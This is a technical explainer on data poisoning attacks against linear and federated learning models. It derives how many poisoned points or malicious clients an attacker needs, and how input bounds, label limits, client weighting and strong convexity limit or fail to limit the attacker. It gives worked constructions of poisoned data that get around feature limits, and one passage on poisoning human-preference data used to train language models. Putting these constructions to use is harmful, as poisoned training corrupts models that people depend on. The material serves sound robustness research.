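Training may never bring a model to a target, even if the model would stay there once it arrived. If the loss is convex with a single minimum and the learning rate is low enough, training always converges to that minimum. A neural network can have many points where training would settle, and it may settle at one other than the target.

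The theorem doesn't provide the poisoned data either, so Lu and colleagues use a numerical search called Gradient Canceling to find it. The search starts from copies of honest points, computes the total gradient at the target and shifts the features of the poisoned points to reduce that gradient's size. After each step, it moves any value outside the input domain back in.

The condition can also show in advance that an attack will fail. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) considers attackers who want a model to misclassify one input. It first constructs parameters that produce the wrong answer, then uses the condition to compute a minimum amount of poisoned data needed to reach them.

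### Linear regression with unlimited labels

In least-squares regression, a client can produce any gradient from a feature vector of fixed length by choosing a suitable label. The hull of these gradients therefore contains every vector, so an attacker can reach every target at any poisoned share. Lu and colleagues prove this for unlimited features and labels, but only the labels have to be unlimited.

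The single-point attack of Farhadkhani and colleagues also survives a limit on features. With the sign error in their paper corrected, the attacker submits the features h, the sum of the honest clients' gradients at the target, with a label 1 higher than the attacker's local model θ predicts. A further change, which is not in their paper either, gives the feature vector length 1:

- features: h/|h|
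- label: θ·h/|h| + |h|

The error at this point is −|h|, so the gradient is −h, as before. In the earlier one-parameter example, the two versions compare as follows.

| Honest clients | Feature h and its label | Feature and label at length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −60 and 1,861 | −1 and 91 |
| 100 | −600 and 180,601 | −1 and 901 |

A limit on features leaves the attacker with full control. The attack that gets around the limit even uses less extreme labels, because the label grows in proportion to the number of clients rather than to its square.

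Client C can do the same under plain averaging with features between 0 and 1. To hold the model at (−4, 0), it needs the gradient (7, 2). It can get this gradient from the features (1, 2/7) and the label −11. The model predicts −4, so the error is 7, and multiplying the features by 7 gives (7, 2).

If the required gradient has mixed signs, C needs two points. At the target (4, 0), the honest gradients are (1, 0) and (0, −2), so C must send (−1, 2). It can average the gradient (−2, 0), from features (1, 0) with label 6, and the gradient (0, 4), from features (0, 1) with label −4.

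### Linear regression with limited labels

Suppose that labels must also lie between 0 and 5. At the target (−4, 0), the model predicts −4x₁, which is never positive. Since labels are never negative, the error (prediction minus label) is never positive, and neither is any entry of a permitted gradient. C needs the gradient (7, 2), so C cannot reach this target, however many data points or clients it controls.

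C can reach the target (0.1, 0.1), but only with many clients. The honest gradients there sum to (−2.9, −1.9). C can offset them with the features (1, 1) and the label 0, for which the model predicts 0.2. No permitted gradient has an entry above 0.2, so C needs at least 15 clients to cancel the −2.9 from the two honest ones. With suitable data, 15 are enough.

The difference between these two targets follows from a general rule derived from the position of zero in the hull. Suppose the features of a permitted input can all vary a little in either direction, and the target's prediction for that input lies strictly between the lowest and highest permitted labels. The attacker can then label this input, and others close to it, either above or below the prediction. The resulting gradients point both ways along enough directions to surround zero, so an attacker with a large enough share can reach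 the target.

Suppose all of the target model's predictions lie at or beyond the same end of the label range. In a model with an intercept, or one whose features are never negative, the errors then all have the same sign and can't cancel, so an attacker can't reach the target unless the target already fits the honest data perfectly.

For example, suppose a relative humidity model has an intercept and its training labels must lie between 0 and 100 per cent. Poisoning cannot make it predict more than 100 per cent for every permitted input, but an attacker with enough data can make it always predict 5 per cent. Limits on both features and labels therefore rule out absurd models but still allow many harmful ones.

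### Classification on a bounded domain

Classification has a fixed list of labels, so limiting the features limits the whole data point. With logistic regression, an attacker can still reach every target if the domain spans the space, meaning that weighted sums of permitted feature vectors can produce any vector.

The attacker can take permitted inputs and draw their labels at random from the target model. If the target gives an input x the probability p for class 1, the attacker labels it 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The gradient is (p − 1)x in the first case and px in the second, so the average is

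p(p − 1)x + (1 − p)px = 0

For each input, the two labels give gradients in opposite directions, and the inputs span the space, so zero lies strictly inside the hull at every target.

Farhadkhani and colleagues reach a similar result for personalised federated learning. Their equivalence between gradient attacks and data poisoning relies on the local PAC\* guarantee, which they prove for linear regression in Theorem 2 and for logistic regression in Theorem 3. Both theorems assume bounded features that vary in every direction, so the equivalence doesn't depend on enormous inputs. The labels can still be enormous in linear regression, since they follow the attacker's local model, but they are 0 or 1 in logistic regression.

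If a model's only parameter is an intercept, an attacker can bring its prediction closer to a target by fabricating more data. Suppose that 90 of 100 honest points have label 1, so a model trained on them predicts label 1 with a probability of 90 per cent. The attacker wants that probability to be 10 per cent and gives about 10 per cent of the fabricated points label 1. The model trained on all the points predicts 17.3 per cent with 1,000 fabricated points, 10.8 per cent with 10,000 and 10.1 per cent with 100,000.

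Adding more points with labels drawn from the target brings the model closer to the target but never fully cancels the honest gradient. The attacker does better with labels more extreme than the target. If all the fabricated points have label 0, 800 of them produce exactly 10 per cent, since 90/900 = 0.1. A target of 1 per cent would take 8,900.

The MNIST experiment of Farhadkhani and colleagues shows a similar increase in the amount of data the attack needs. The attacker first used 2,000 images, which could contain invalid pixel values. In a second version, the researchers divided each image by its largest value and set negative pixels to zero. The attack was just as effective but took about 100,000 images, even though it faced only two honest clients instead of ten. The most informative images, which lie on the boundaries between digits, may not exist within the permitted range.

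Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many points an attacker needs in a related system. Developers of language models often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then fit a logistic model that predicts the preference from the difference between the answers' feature vectors. In the paper, each feature vector has length at most 1, and training adds a penalty of (c/2)|w|² to discourage a long parameter vector w.

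With no honest data, the attacker only has to cancel the gradient of the penalty, cw, whose dot product with w is c|w|². Each fabricated comparison contributes a gradient whose dot product with w is at best about −0.278, the same limit that Lu and colleagues found for logistic regression. Nika and colleagues show that c|w|²/0.278 copies of a single comparison, rounded up, are enough. If c is 1, a target w of length 10 takes 360 comparisons and one of length 20 takes 1,437. Honest data can increase the number needed but don't make the attack impossible. The result assumes that the attacker can find two answers whose features differ by any vector the attack requires, so the available differences must cover every direction.

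The loss function can make some targets unreachable even when inputs are unbounded. Lu and colleagues construct a loss that is zero for every correctly classified point. At any target, correctly classified points therefore have no gradient, and misclassified points all pull towards a shorter parameter vector. No point pulls the other way, so a target that misclassifies even one honest point is unreachable, however large the attacker's share. They doubt that this loss is sensible in practice. Its slope is also zero when the score is zero, so a model with all-zero parameters has no gradient to learn from.

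### Domains with a missing direction

A domain misses a direction v if v·x = 0 for every permitted input x. For example, a domain in which two features are always equal misses the direction (1, −1). Every gradient in a linear model is a multiple of an input or an average of such multiples, so training never changes v·w, where w is the model's weight vector. The attacker therefore cannot reach any target for which v·w differs from its value at the start of training.

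Suppose a model with two equal features starts with weights (0, 0). An attacker may be able to move them to (2, 2), but never to (3, 1). Both settings predict 4x when the two features equal x, so they have the same gradients on permitted data. Under Lu and colleagues' definition, (3, 1) is therefore reachable whenever (2, 2) is, although training from (0, 0) can't get there.

The attacker has lost control over the parameters in this direction, but has not lost control over any prediction for a permitted input. This lost control matters only if the finished model receives inputs from outside the domain. Suppose a system requires black corners in its training pictures and the corner parameters of its linear classifier start at zero. Those parameters stay at zero, so no attacker can train the model to react to a white mark in a corner.

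The attacker loses more control if its own domain lacks a direction that the honest clients' domain includes. This could be the case if its devices lack one of the sensors. Suppose client C's second feature must be zero but its labels are unlimited. C can still set the first parameter to any value, but the second stays at 2, the value that fits client B. C can therefore reach (−4, 2) but not (−4, 0), and adding data points or clients with the same restriction doesn't change this.

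### A fixed number of clients with equal weight

Most of the attacks above work because the attacker's data can eventually outweigh the honest data. Under a plain average, however, even a client with a million data points sends only one average gradient, whose norm is at most that of the largest permitted gradient.

Suppose n honest clients and m attackers take part, and no attacker's gradient is longer than G. Suppose also that the honest clients' average loss f is μ-strongly convex, which implies that its gradients at any two models differ by at least μ times the distance between the models. The following bound is a simple consequence of strong convexity, although none of the papers above gives it in this form.

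If training comes to rest at a model w′, the honest gradients there sum to n∇f(w′), and the attackers' gradients must cancel them. The attackers' gradients add up to a vector of length at most mG, so

|∇f(w′)| ≤ mG/n

At the honest clients' optimum w°, the gradient of f is zero. By strong convexity, |∇f(w′)| is therefore at least μ|w′ − w°|. Combining the two inequalities gives

|w′ − w°| ≤ mG/(nμ)

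With five attackers for every 100 honest clients, G = 1 and μ = 0.1, the limit is 0.05 × 1/0.1 = 0.5. The attackers cannot reach any target further than this from the honest optimum, however much data they fabricate. If feature vectors have length at most 1, a shift of 0.5 changes a model's score by at most 0.5. In logistic regression, this could raise a probability from 50 per cent to at most 62 per cent.

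If the learning rate is low enough, attackers can't keep the model further than mG/(nμ) from w°, even by changing their gradients every round. Each round pulls the model back towards w° by a fixed fraction of the distance, and beyond that limit the pull is stronger than the attackers' push.

In least squares, no single G bounds the gradients at every model, because gradients grow with the parameters. If attackers compute their gradients correctly, however, the length of the longest permitted gradient at w° is a large enough G. Their losses are convex, so their pull in any direction never strengthens as the model moves that way.

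For client C, the honest optimum is (3, 2), n is 2, m is 1 and μ is 0.5. If features range from 0 to 1 and labels from 0 to 5, the longest gradient at that optimum has length 7.07 and comes from the features (1, 1) with the label 0. The limit on the distance is therefore also 7.07. C's target, (−4, 0), is 7.28 away, so the limit just excludes it. The actual movement can be much smaller than the limit. Training on the data point with the longest gradient moves the model by only 2.4, to about (1.33, 0.33).

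A better aggregation rule can't eliminate the factor m/n if honest clients disagree. Farhadkhani and colleagues show this with an example where 100 clients have data that favour a value of 0 for a parameter and five have data that favour 1. If the five are attackers, the honest clients agree on 0, and the server should choose 0. But if five of the clients favouring 0 are attackers, the honest average is 5/100, or 0.05. The server receives the same data in both cases, so no rule can give the right answer in both. These attackers can use ordinary inputs, so a bounded domain doesn't help.

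Equal weights also have a drawback. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that a client's influence should grow with its data, because an honest client with more data is more reliable. They tested this on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, after giving 60 per cent of the training images random labels. One client held 60,000 images and ten others held ten each. A linear global model reached 80 per cent accuracy when clients' losses grew with their data, but 55 per cent when each client's loss was an average. The difference was much smaller without the random labels.

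Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the bound doesn't apply to them. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) instead computes a region that contains every path the parameters could take during training under a limited attack. In one test on household electricity data, an attacker could shift the features of 2,000 data points by up to 0.02. The poisoned paths stayed close to the clean one, and the computed region was wider than their spread.

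### What it takes to remove control

A bounded input domain prevents an attacker from fully controlling a linear model if labels are also bounded, each client's weight is capped, the attacker can add only a limited number of clients, and the honest clients' average loss is strongly convex. The attacker can then move the model only within a fixed distance of the honest optimum. If one of these conditions fails, the attacker regains some or all of its control.

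| Condition that fails | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Bounded labels in regression | Reach any target with one or two data points of ordinary length |
| A cap on each client's weight | Reach any target in logistic regression by adding data, if the domain spans the space |
| A limit on the attacker's clients | Reach the same targets by adding clients |
| Strong convexity | Set any parameter that the honest data leave undetermined |

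The limit on clients is hard to guarantee on an open platform. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

Strong convexity can fail because of the honest data. If all honest pictures have black corners but the rules allow white ones, the honest loss doesn't depend on the corner parameters. A single client can set them as it likes by submitting pictures with white corners and labels drawn from its target. Logistic regression also loses its curvature when the model becomes very confident. The server can solve both problems by adding a penalty on long parameter vectors, which it can compute without seeing any data. For example, a penalty of 0.05|w|² guarantees that μ is at least 0.1.

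## How many poisoned points and clients an attacker needs

An attacker can easily fabricate data points, but each extra client requires another device or account. The number of points a single attacker needs can grow with the square of the number of honest clients. If the server gives every client the same weight, extra points can't make up for a shortage of clients, and the number of clients the attacker needs grows in proportion to the number of honest ones.

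### Points for a single attacker

The attack of Farhadkhani and colleagues needs either one point whose features grow in proportion to N, the number of clients, or about N² points with features of ordinary length. An attacker can make the N² points by dividing the single point's features and label by N and submitting N² copies of the result. Each copy's error is then N times smaller and its squared error N² times smaller, so the total loss stays the same.

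The labels, however, still grow as N after the division, because the original label grows as N². In the earlier example with 100 honest clients, the single point had the feature −600 and the label 180,601. Dividing both by 100 gives 10,000 copies of a point with the feature −6 and a label of about 1,806. A single point with the feature −1 and the label 901 has the same effect, so the copies don't help the attacker if labels are unlimited, and their labels exceed the limit if there is one.

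Suppose labels must lie between −Y and Y. As before, the attacker needs the local model θ = w\* + h/(2λ), where h is the sum of the honest clients' gradients at the target w\*. It also needs the gradients of its data at θ to add up to −h.

Let K be the length of θ, and let s be the prediction of θ for a data point with label y. The point's gradient is (s − y)x, and its component in the direction opposite to θ is

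(y − s)s/K

This is largest when y = Y and s = Y/2, where it equals Y²/(4K). The attacker needs a total of θ·h/K in this direction, so the number of points must be at least

4(θ·h)/Y²

Both θ and h grow in proportion to N, so the minimum number of poisoned points grows as N². The attacker can achieve this minimum with copies of a single point with label Y and features (Y/2)h/(θ·h), if the domain permits those features.

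In the same example with ten honest clients, h is −60 and θ is −31. If labels must lie between −5 and 5, the attacker needs 298 points with the label 5 and a feature of about −0.08. The feature has to be this small because, for a feature of −1, the attacker's local model predicts 31, far above any permitted label, so such a point would move the model back towards zero.

The number of points needed grows in the same way for logistic regression. The dot product of θ with a point's gradient is never below about −0.2785, so the attacker needs at least (θ·h)/0.2785 points. Farhadkhani and colleagues estimate informally that the data needed for classification grows in proportion to N. But as the local model's parameter vector gets longer, each point can push it outwards less strongly, which adds a second factor of N.

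If m attackers share the work, each has to cancel only h/m, so its local model can be shorter and each of its points has more influence. When N is large, the m attackers together need only about 1/m as many points as a single attacker.

| Honest clients | Least squares, one attacker | Least squares, one attacker per ten honest clients | Logistic regression, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 298 | 298 | 6,700 |
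| 100 | 28,896 | 2,980 | 650,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,880,960 | 29,800 | 65 million |

Even growth as N² may not hinder an attacker much. If every honest client holds 6,000 points, the lone attacker in the least-squares example needs less data than all the honest clients combined, as long as there are no more than about 2,000 honest clients. These systems don't limit how much data one client may contribute.

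### Clients with equal weight

Under a plain average, the attackers' gradients must again cancel the honest clients'. Let g be the average gradient of n honest clients at the target, and G the length of the longest permitted gradient there. Then m attackers can hold the model at the target only if

m ≥ n|g|/G

The number of attackers needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of honest clients. The minimum share of all clients that must be attackers is |g|/(|g| + G), regardless of the system's size.

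For example, with features from 0 to 1 and labels from 0 to 5, client C needed 15 attacking clients against two honest ones to reach its target of (0.1, 0.1). Against 100 copies each of clients A and B, it would need at least 1,450. Attackers make up about 88 per cent of all clients in both cases.

The input bound limits G. In logistic regression, G is at most R, the greatest permitted length of a feature vector. If |g| is 0.5, the attackers need at least a third of all clients when R is 1, but only about 5 per cent when R is 10. The minimum can be higher, because the domain may not permit a gradient of length G in the direction the attackers need.

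### Weighting clients by the data they declare

McMahan and colleagues' weighting by data points removes this protection. The server can't count the data, so it has to rely on the number each client declares. If every honest client holds q points and every attacker declares d, the requirement becomes

m ≥ (q/d) × n|g|/G

Suppose that 1,000 honest clients hold 100 points each, |g| is 0.1 and G is 1. If clients are weighted equally, the attacker needs at least 100 clients. If they are weighted by the number of points they declare, one client can have the same influence by declaring 10,000 points. It can compute its update from one point and declare the other 9,999 without fabricating them.

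If the server caps the number of points it counts per client, the attacker again needs a minimum number of clients. In this example, a cap of 500 points means the attacker needs at least 20 clients, and a cap of 100 points brings the minimum back to 100 clients. The protection depends on the ratio of the cap to the average number of points an honest client holds, so a cap far above what most clients hold gives little protection.

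A low cap also discards information from honest clients with a lot of data. Farhadkhani and colleagues give a statistical reason for letting a client's influence grow with its data. If the data points are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability under a model is a sum with one term per point, so a client with more points should contribute more terms. In their FashionMNIST test, where all the clients were honest, a two-layer neural network reached 79 per cent accuracy with sums and 58 per cent with averages. The linear model's results were similar.

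### A threshold for logistic regression

The requirement m ≥ n|g|/G uses only the length of the gradients. Theorem 2 of Lu and colleagues uses the gradients' dot product with the target model w, which can give a stricter limit. The theorem applies to any linear model whose loss depends only on the score w·x and the label.

For every possible data point, take the dot product of w with the point's gradient. Let a be the lowest value this can have and b the highest. Write c for w·g, the same product for the honest average. Lu and colleagues state the result as a share of all data, but the ratio of poisoned to honest data is simpler:

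- If c is positive, the ratio must be at least c/|a|.
- If c is negative, it must be at least |c|/b.

The same ratios apply to equally weighted clients. The first case follows from the dot product of w with the sum of all gradients, which must be zero at the target. The honest clients contribute nc. Each attacker contributes at least a, which is negative, so m attackers can cancel nc only if m|a| ≥ nc. The second case works the same way with b.

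A positive c means that the honest data pull towards a shorter parameter vector, because the server subtracts the gradient. This is typical of a target that is confidently wrong. The attackers have to lengthen the vector, which in logistic regression takes correctly classified points. For a point with label 1 and score s, the push is

s/(1 + eˢ)

The push is 0.189 at a score of 0.5 and 0.269 at a score of 1. It peaks at about 0.2785 when the score is 1.28, then falls to 0.238 at a score of 2 and 0.033 at a score of 5. With unbounded features, the threshold is therefore

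τ = (w·g)/0.2785

or zero if w·g is negative. If w·g is 0.1 and there are 1,000 honest clients, the attacker needs at least 360 clients. If the domain keeps every score between −0.5 and 0.5, each attacker can push by at most 0.1888, and the minimum rises to 530.

Limiting scores to a maximum above 1.28 doesn't change τ, because the attacker's best points still satisfy the limit. If feature vectors can point in any direction and have length up to R, the highest score is |w|R. A bound of R = 1 therefore raises τ only for targets with parameter vectors shorter than 1.28, and a bound of R = 55, the length of the brightest colour picture, raises it only for targets with parameter vectors shorter than about 0.023.

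The bound matters more when w·g is negative, which happens when the target is less confident than the honest data warrant. The attackers then have to shorten the vector, and misclassified points with high scores shorten it very effectively. Both columns of the following table give the minimum number of attackers needed against 1,000 honest clients.

| Largest permitted score, positive or negative | w·g = 0.1 | w·g = −0.1 |
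|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 914 | 712 |
| 0.5 | 530 | 322 |
| 1 | 372 | 137 |
| 5 | 360 | 21 |
| No limit | 360 | 1 |

### Why the threshold is not enough on a bounded domain

With unbounded features, Lu and colleagues prove that an attacker who meets the threshold can reach the target. The proof replaces each poisoned feature vector x with a multiple of g that has the same score:

x′ = g(w·x)/(w·g)

The error depends only on the score and the label, so it doesn't change. All the poisoned gradients now lie on the same line as g and can cancel it exactly.

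A bounded domain might not contain these replacements. If |g| is 0.5, w·g is 0.1 and R is 1, a point with a score of 1.28 would need features of length 1.28 × 0.5/0.1 = 6.4, which exceeds the bound. With 1,000 honest clients, the length requirement, m ≥ n|g|/G, then gives at least 500 attackers, while the threshold gives only 360. The replacements are also impossible if pixels can't be negative and the gradient has mixed signs.

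A remark in Lu and colleagues' appendix extends the result to any domain, bounded or not, but their more general Theorem 5 requires the domain to contain the replacements. On a bounded domain, the threshold can therefore rule out an attack but can't guarantee that one will succeed.

### Choosing a less confident target

An attacker who cares only about predictions can lower the threshold by scaling down the target model's parameters. Halving every parameter of a linear classifier changes its confidence but not the class it chooses. When Lu and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on MNIST digits, halving the target's parameters reduced τ from 1.15 to 0.54. With poisoned data equal to 3 per cent of the honest data, aiming for the original target lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, and aiming for the halved target lowered it by 44.

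With unbounded features, the attacker can bring the threshold arbitrarily close to zero by shrinking the target further. A bounded domain prevents this because the scores shrink with the target and each attacker's influence weakens.

Suppose a model has one parameter and every honest client holds a point with feature 1 and label 1. An attacker wants to make the parameter slightly negative, which misclassifies all of these points. Near zero, each honest gradient is about −½. An attacker's point with feature R and label 0 has a gradient of about R/2, so the attacker needs about one client for every R honest ones. That means as many clients as there are honest ones if R is 1, a tenth as many if R is 10, and only one if R is unbounded. The input bound therefore protects best when it is close to the length of honest clients' feature vectors.

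### Tests of the threshold

Lu and colleagues first tested the threshold τ on 200 two-dimensional points, made by adding small random shifts to four points. They chose many target models that misclassified every point and computed τ for each. Their Gradient Canceling attack reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to zero only when the ratio of poisoned to honest data was at least τ.

Lu and colleagues found a similar transition with ten features and with MNIST images of 1s and 7s. Targets near the threshold became harder to reach as the number of features grew. The researchers attribute this to the numerical search, which converges less easily in higher dimensions.

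A smaller test, with three honest points, covered both sides of the threshold. With a target whose τ was about 0.67, the search failed at a ratio of 0.52 for every learning rate tried. Dividing the target by 1.1 lowered τ to about 0.51, and the search then succeeded at the same ratio.

For larger models, the targets came from a method that damages a model by changing its parameters directly. The next table compares the accuracy lost by these targets with the accuracy lost by models trained on poisoned data. The column headings 3, 10 and 100 per cent give the amount of poisoned data relative to the honest data, and losses are in percentage points.

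| Model and data | τ | 3% | 10% | 100% | At τ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.15 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 2.48 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 20.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.98 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 24.8 |

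At the threshold, the poisoned models lost almost as much accuracy as the targets, but most of that loss occurred with much less poisoned data. The logistic model needed more poisoned than honest data to match its target, but a tenth as much poisoned as honest data caused 90 per cent of the damage. The threshold is the amount of poisoned data needed to produce specific parameters, so an attacker who only wants a bad model can use far less.

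These values of τ come from the two-class formula, which predicted the results better than the multi-class formula that Lu and colleagues proved. The proved threshold is about four times lower for ten classes and 11 times lower for TinyImageNet, and it is only a necessary condition. The table therefore supports the two-class formula as a rule of thumb for these models, not as a limit that no attack could beat.

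The search behaved as the theory predicts when the amount of poisoned data was below the threshold τ. Lu and colleagues fixed that amount at 100 per cent and raised τ by choosing increasingly damaging targets on MNIST. The total gradient at the target then settled above zero, so training could not converge there.

The poisoned images in the table could have pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped them to the range of the training data, the attack became weaker. With 100 per cent poisoned data, the loss fell from 67 to 29 points for logistic regression and from 23.8 to 13.3 for the convolutional network. That amount of poison is just above the convolutional network's threshold of 0.98, yet the clipped images did far less damage than the target. A better search might find more effective images within the range, but this result fits the conclusion that meeting the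 threshold isn't enough on a bounded domain.

### Limits for any learning rule

A server could replace the average with a rule that resists outliers, but Farhadkhani and colleagues prove two limits on every such rule. Both limits extend earlier results about gradient attacks to data poisoning.

Suppose that F of N clients are attackers, and each honest client has a preferred model and supplies plenty of data that fit it. The goal is to find the average of the honest clients' preferred models. A rule has error factor C if, apart from an error that vanishes with more data, its result is never further from this average than C times the largest distance between two honest clients' preferred models.

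No rule can guarantee any finite error factor if F is at least N/2. Suppose the best value of a parameter is −1 for half of the clients and 1 for the other half. If only the first half is honest, the honest clients agree perfectly, so the rule must return −1. By the same reasoning, it must return 1 if only the second half is honest. The server receives the same data in both cases, so no rule can do both.

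With fewer attackers, no rule can guarantee an error factor below F/(N − F), the ratio of attackers to honest clients. In the earlier example of 100 clients who prefer 0 and five who prefer 1, this minimum is 5/100. It rises to 0.25 when 20 per cent of clients are attackers, and to about 0.43 when 30 per cent are.

An input bound lowers neither limit, because these attackers need only ordinary data. The second limit is zero error when all honest clients agree, so it matters most for contested questions, such as which posts a platform should remove.

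### How many clients attackers are likely to have

Attack studies often assume that the attacker controls a large share of all clients. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) uses 20 per cent by default and tests shares from 1 to 30 per cent. The paper notes that 20 per cent of a system with a million clients would be 200,000 devices.

In logistic regression with unbounded features, an attacker who controls 20 per cent of clients, or one for every four honest clients, could hold the model only at targets where w·g is at most about 0.07. Holding it at the target with w·g = 0.1 takes 360 malicious clients out of 1,360, or 26 per cent, which is within the range that Mouri and colleagues tested. If the domain limits scores to 0.5, it takes 530 out of 1,530, or 35 per cent, which is outside that range. In a system with a million clients, the bound would raise the number of devices the attacker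 needs from about 265,000 to about 346,000.

In Pan and colleagues' study, attackers controlled five of the 50 clients. These attackers, like those in Mouri and colleagues' study, could send any update they liked. The damage in these studies is therefore weak evidence of how many clients an attacker would need if it had to compute its updates from permitted data.

Attackers may well be unable to get such shares. Mouri and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Shejwalkar and colleagues that large groups of coordinated attackers are impractical, because coordination takes a lot of resources and increases the risk of detection. When the clients are organisations such as hospitals, there are usually only tens or hundreds of them. To control 20 per cent of 50 hospitals, an attacker would have to break into ten separately secured networks.

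Mouri and colleagues respond with an attack that needs no communication between the malicious clients. Malware infects many phones, and each phone crafts its own update from the global models it receives. Data poisoning can also work without communication during training. In the logistic example, with suitable features, every attacker could submit the same data point, chosen in advance. Whoever chooses the point must be able to estimate the honest clients' average gradient at the target.

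In systems with very many phones, the server usually selects only a few clients per round. Mouri and colleagues simulate 50,000 clients, from which the server picks 500 per round. If attackers control 20 per cent of the clients, about 100 of those picked are attackers, usually between 80 and 120. The server would select a single attacker among the 50,000 about once in 100 rounds. In the other 99, only honest clients would update the model, and their updates would pull it back.

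Fake clients make it easier to reach a large share, because one machine can imitate many phones. Mouri and colleagues point out that a server can counter this by verifying its clients. If fake clients get through, the minimum numbers in this section stay the same, but adding a client takes the attacker little more effort than adding a data point.

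## How much damage permitted inputs can do to linear models

Client C can't reach its target (−4, 0) when features and labels are both limited, but it can still move the final model from (3, 2) to about (1.33, 0.33). The model's predictions for clients A and B, which used to be exact, are then 1.67 too low.

In classification, the attacker only needs a model that puts enough honest points on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes, and many models do that. How far a few permitted points can move the boundary depends on how extreme they can be in the direction the model uses to separate the classes.

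### The width of the permitted set

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, asked why the same attacks ruin linear classifiers on some datasets and barely affect them on others. A linear classifier chooses the class by the sign of its score, w·x + b, where b is the intercept. The projected constraint size is the width of the permitted set C as this classifier measures it:

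Size = (highest w·x in C) − (lowest w·x in C)

If a linear model has weights w = (3, −4) and both features must lie between 0 and 1, w·x ranges from −4 at (0, 1) to 3 at (1, 0). The size of this range is 7, the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the inputs must instead lie in a ball of radius R, the size is 2R|w|. For this model |w| = 5, so the size is 10 when R = 1.

The size of the possible damage depends on both the model and the input limits. MNIST images have 784 pixels. If each pixel lies between 0 and 1, the size is |w|, the length of the weight vector, for a model that uses a single pixel, but 28|w| for a model that gives all pixels equally large weights.

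### A limit on the damage

Suya and colleagues work mainly with the hinge loss, which is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

for a point with label y, either 1 or −1. The loss is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1. It is at least 1 for every misclassified point, so the average hinge loss is never lower than the error rate.

Let ε be the ratio of poisoned to honest points, and L the average loss on honest data of a model trained without poison. Suya and colleagues prove that

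error rate after poisoning ≤ L + ε(1 + Size)

The proof compares the losses of the clean and poisoned models on the combined data. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned model's total can't exceed the clean model's. The clean model's loss on the honest data is L. If its boundary passes through the permitted set, no permitted point has a score further from zero than Size, so its loss on each poisoned point is at most 1 + Size. A similar limit holds for logistic regression. If the server gives every client equal weight, the same argument works with ε as the ratio of malicious to honest clients.

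Suppose the only feature lies between 0 and 1, and the honest classes cluster tightly around 0.4 and 0.6. The model needs a weight of 10 to give every honest point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The size is then 10, and 3 per cent poisoned data can cause an error rate of at most 0.03 × 11, or 33 per cent. If the classes cluster around 0 and 1 instead, they are further apart, so a weight of 2 is enough and the limit falls to 9 per cent, even though the permitted inputs are the same.

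Spread within the classes also matters, because it leaves more honest points near the boundary, where a small shift misclassifies them. Suya and colleagues worked out the best attack for a simplified model with one feature and a weight of either 1 or −1. Each honest class follows a bell curve, and poisoned points must lie between −u and u. The best attack places poisoned points only at −u and u, each labelled as the class at the other end. If these points cause enough loss, training flips the sign of the weight and the model misclassifies most points. Otherwise they only shift the boundary slightly.

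With 3 per cent poisoned data and a standard deviation of 1 in each class, their formulas give the following results.

| Class averages | Error without poison | Error if the weight doesn't flip | Smallest u that flips it | Error after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 96.2 | 97.7% |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 26.7 | 69.1% |

A bound of 90 would therefore protect the well-separated classes almost completely but do nothing for the others. The sudden jump comes from allowing only two weights. An ordinary model can also shrink its weights gradually, so its accuracy need not collapse at a single value of u.

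### Results with 3 per cent poisoned data

Suya and colleagues then attacked real datasets with four of the strongest known methods and recorded the most damaging result for each dataset. The attacker knew all the honest training and test data and could add poisoned points equal to 3 per cent of the training data. No filter screened these points, but they had to stay within a box. For Enron, a collection of emails for training spam filters, and Dogfish, a set of dog and fish pictures, the box limited each feature to the range between its lowest and highest values in the honest data.

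The table shows results for a linear support vector machine, a classifier that minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on long weight vectors. The gap is the distance between the class averages along w. The last two columns give the gap divided by the standard deviation within the classes, and the gap divided by the projected constraint size.

| Dataset | Error without poison (%) | Added error (points) | Gap / standard deviation | Gap / size |
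|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Logistic regression gave similar results. On Enron, the permitted set is about 100 times as wide as the gap between the classes, compared with about four times for the digits 6 and 9. The permitted set is so wide partly because it limits each feature separately. A poisoned email may contain every word as often as the honest email that uses that word most, although no honest email comes close to doing so for all words at once.

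A model's accuracy before the attack was a poor predictor of how well it resisted. Removing the 3 per cent of emails closest to the decision boundary cut the initial error on Enron from 2.9 to 0.2 per cent, but the attack was just as damaging. The initial error on Adult was above 20 per cent, and the attack raised it only slightly.

The Dogfish figure is less certain than the others. Suya and colleagues give values from 7.9 to about 9 points, based on both training and test pictures. The error rose from 0.8 to 31.8 per cent on test pictures alone, but reached only 6.5 per cent on training pictures. They attribute this difference to the dataset's small size and many features, which let the attacker tailor the poison to the test pictures it had seen.

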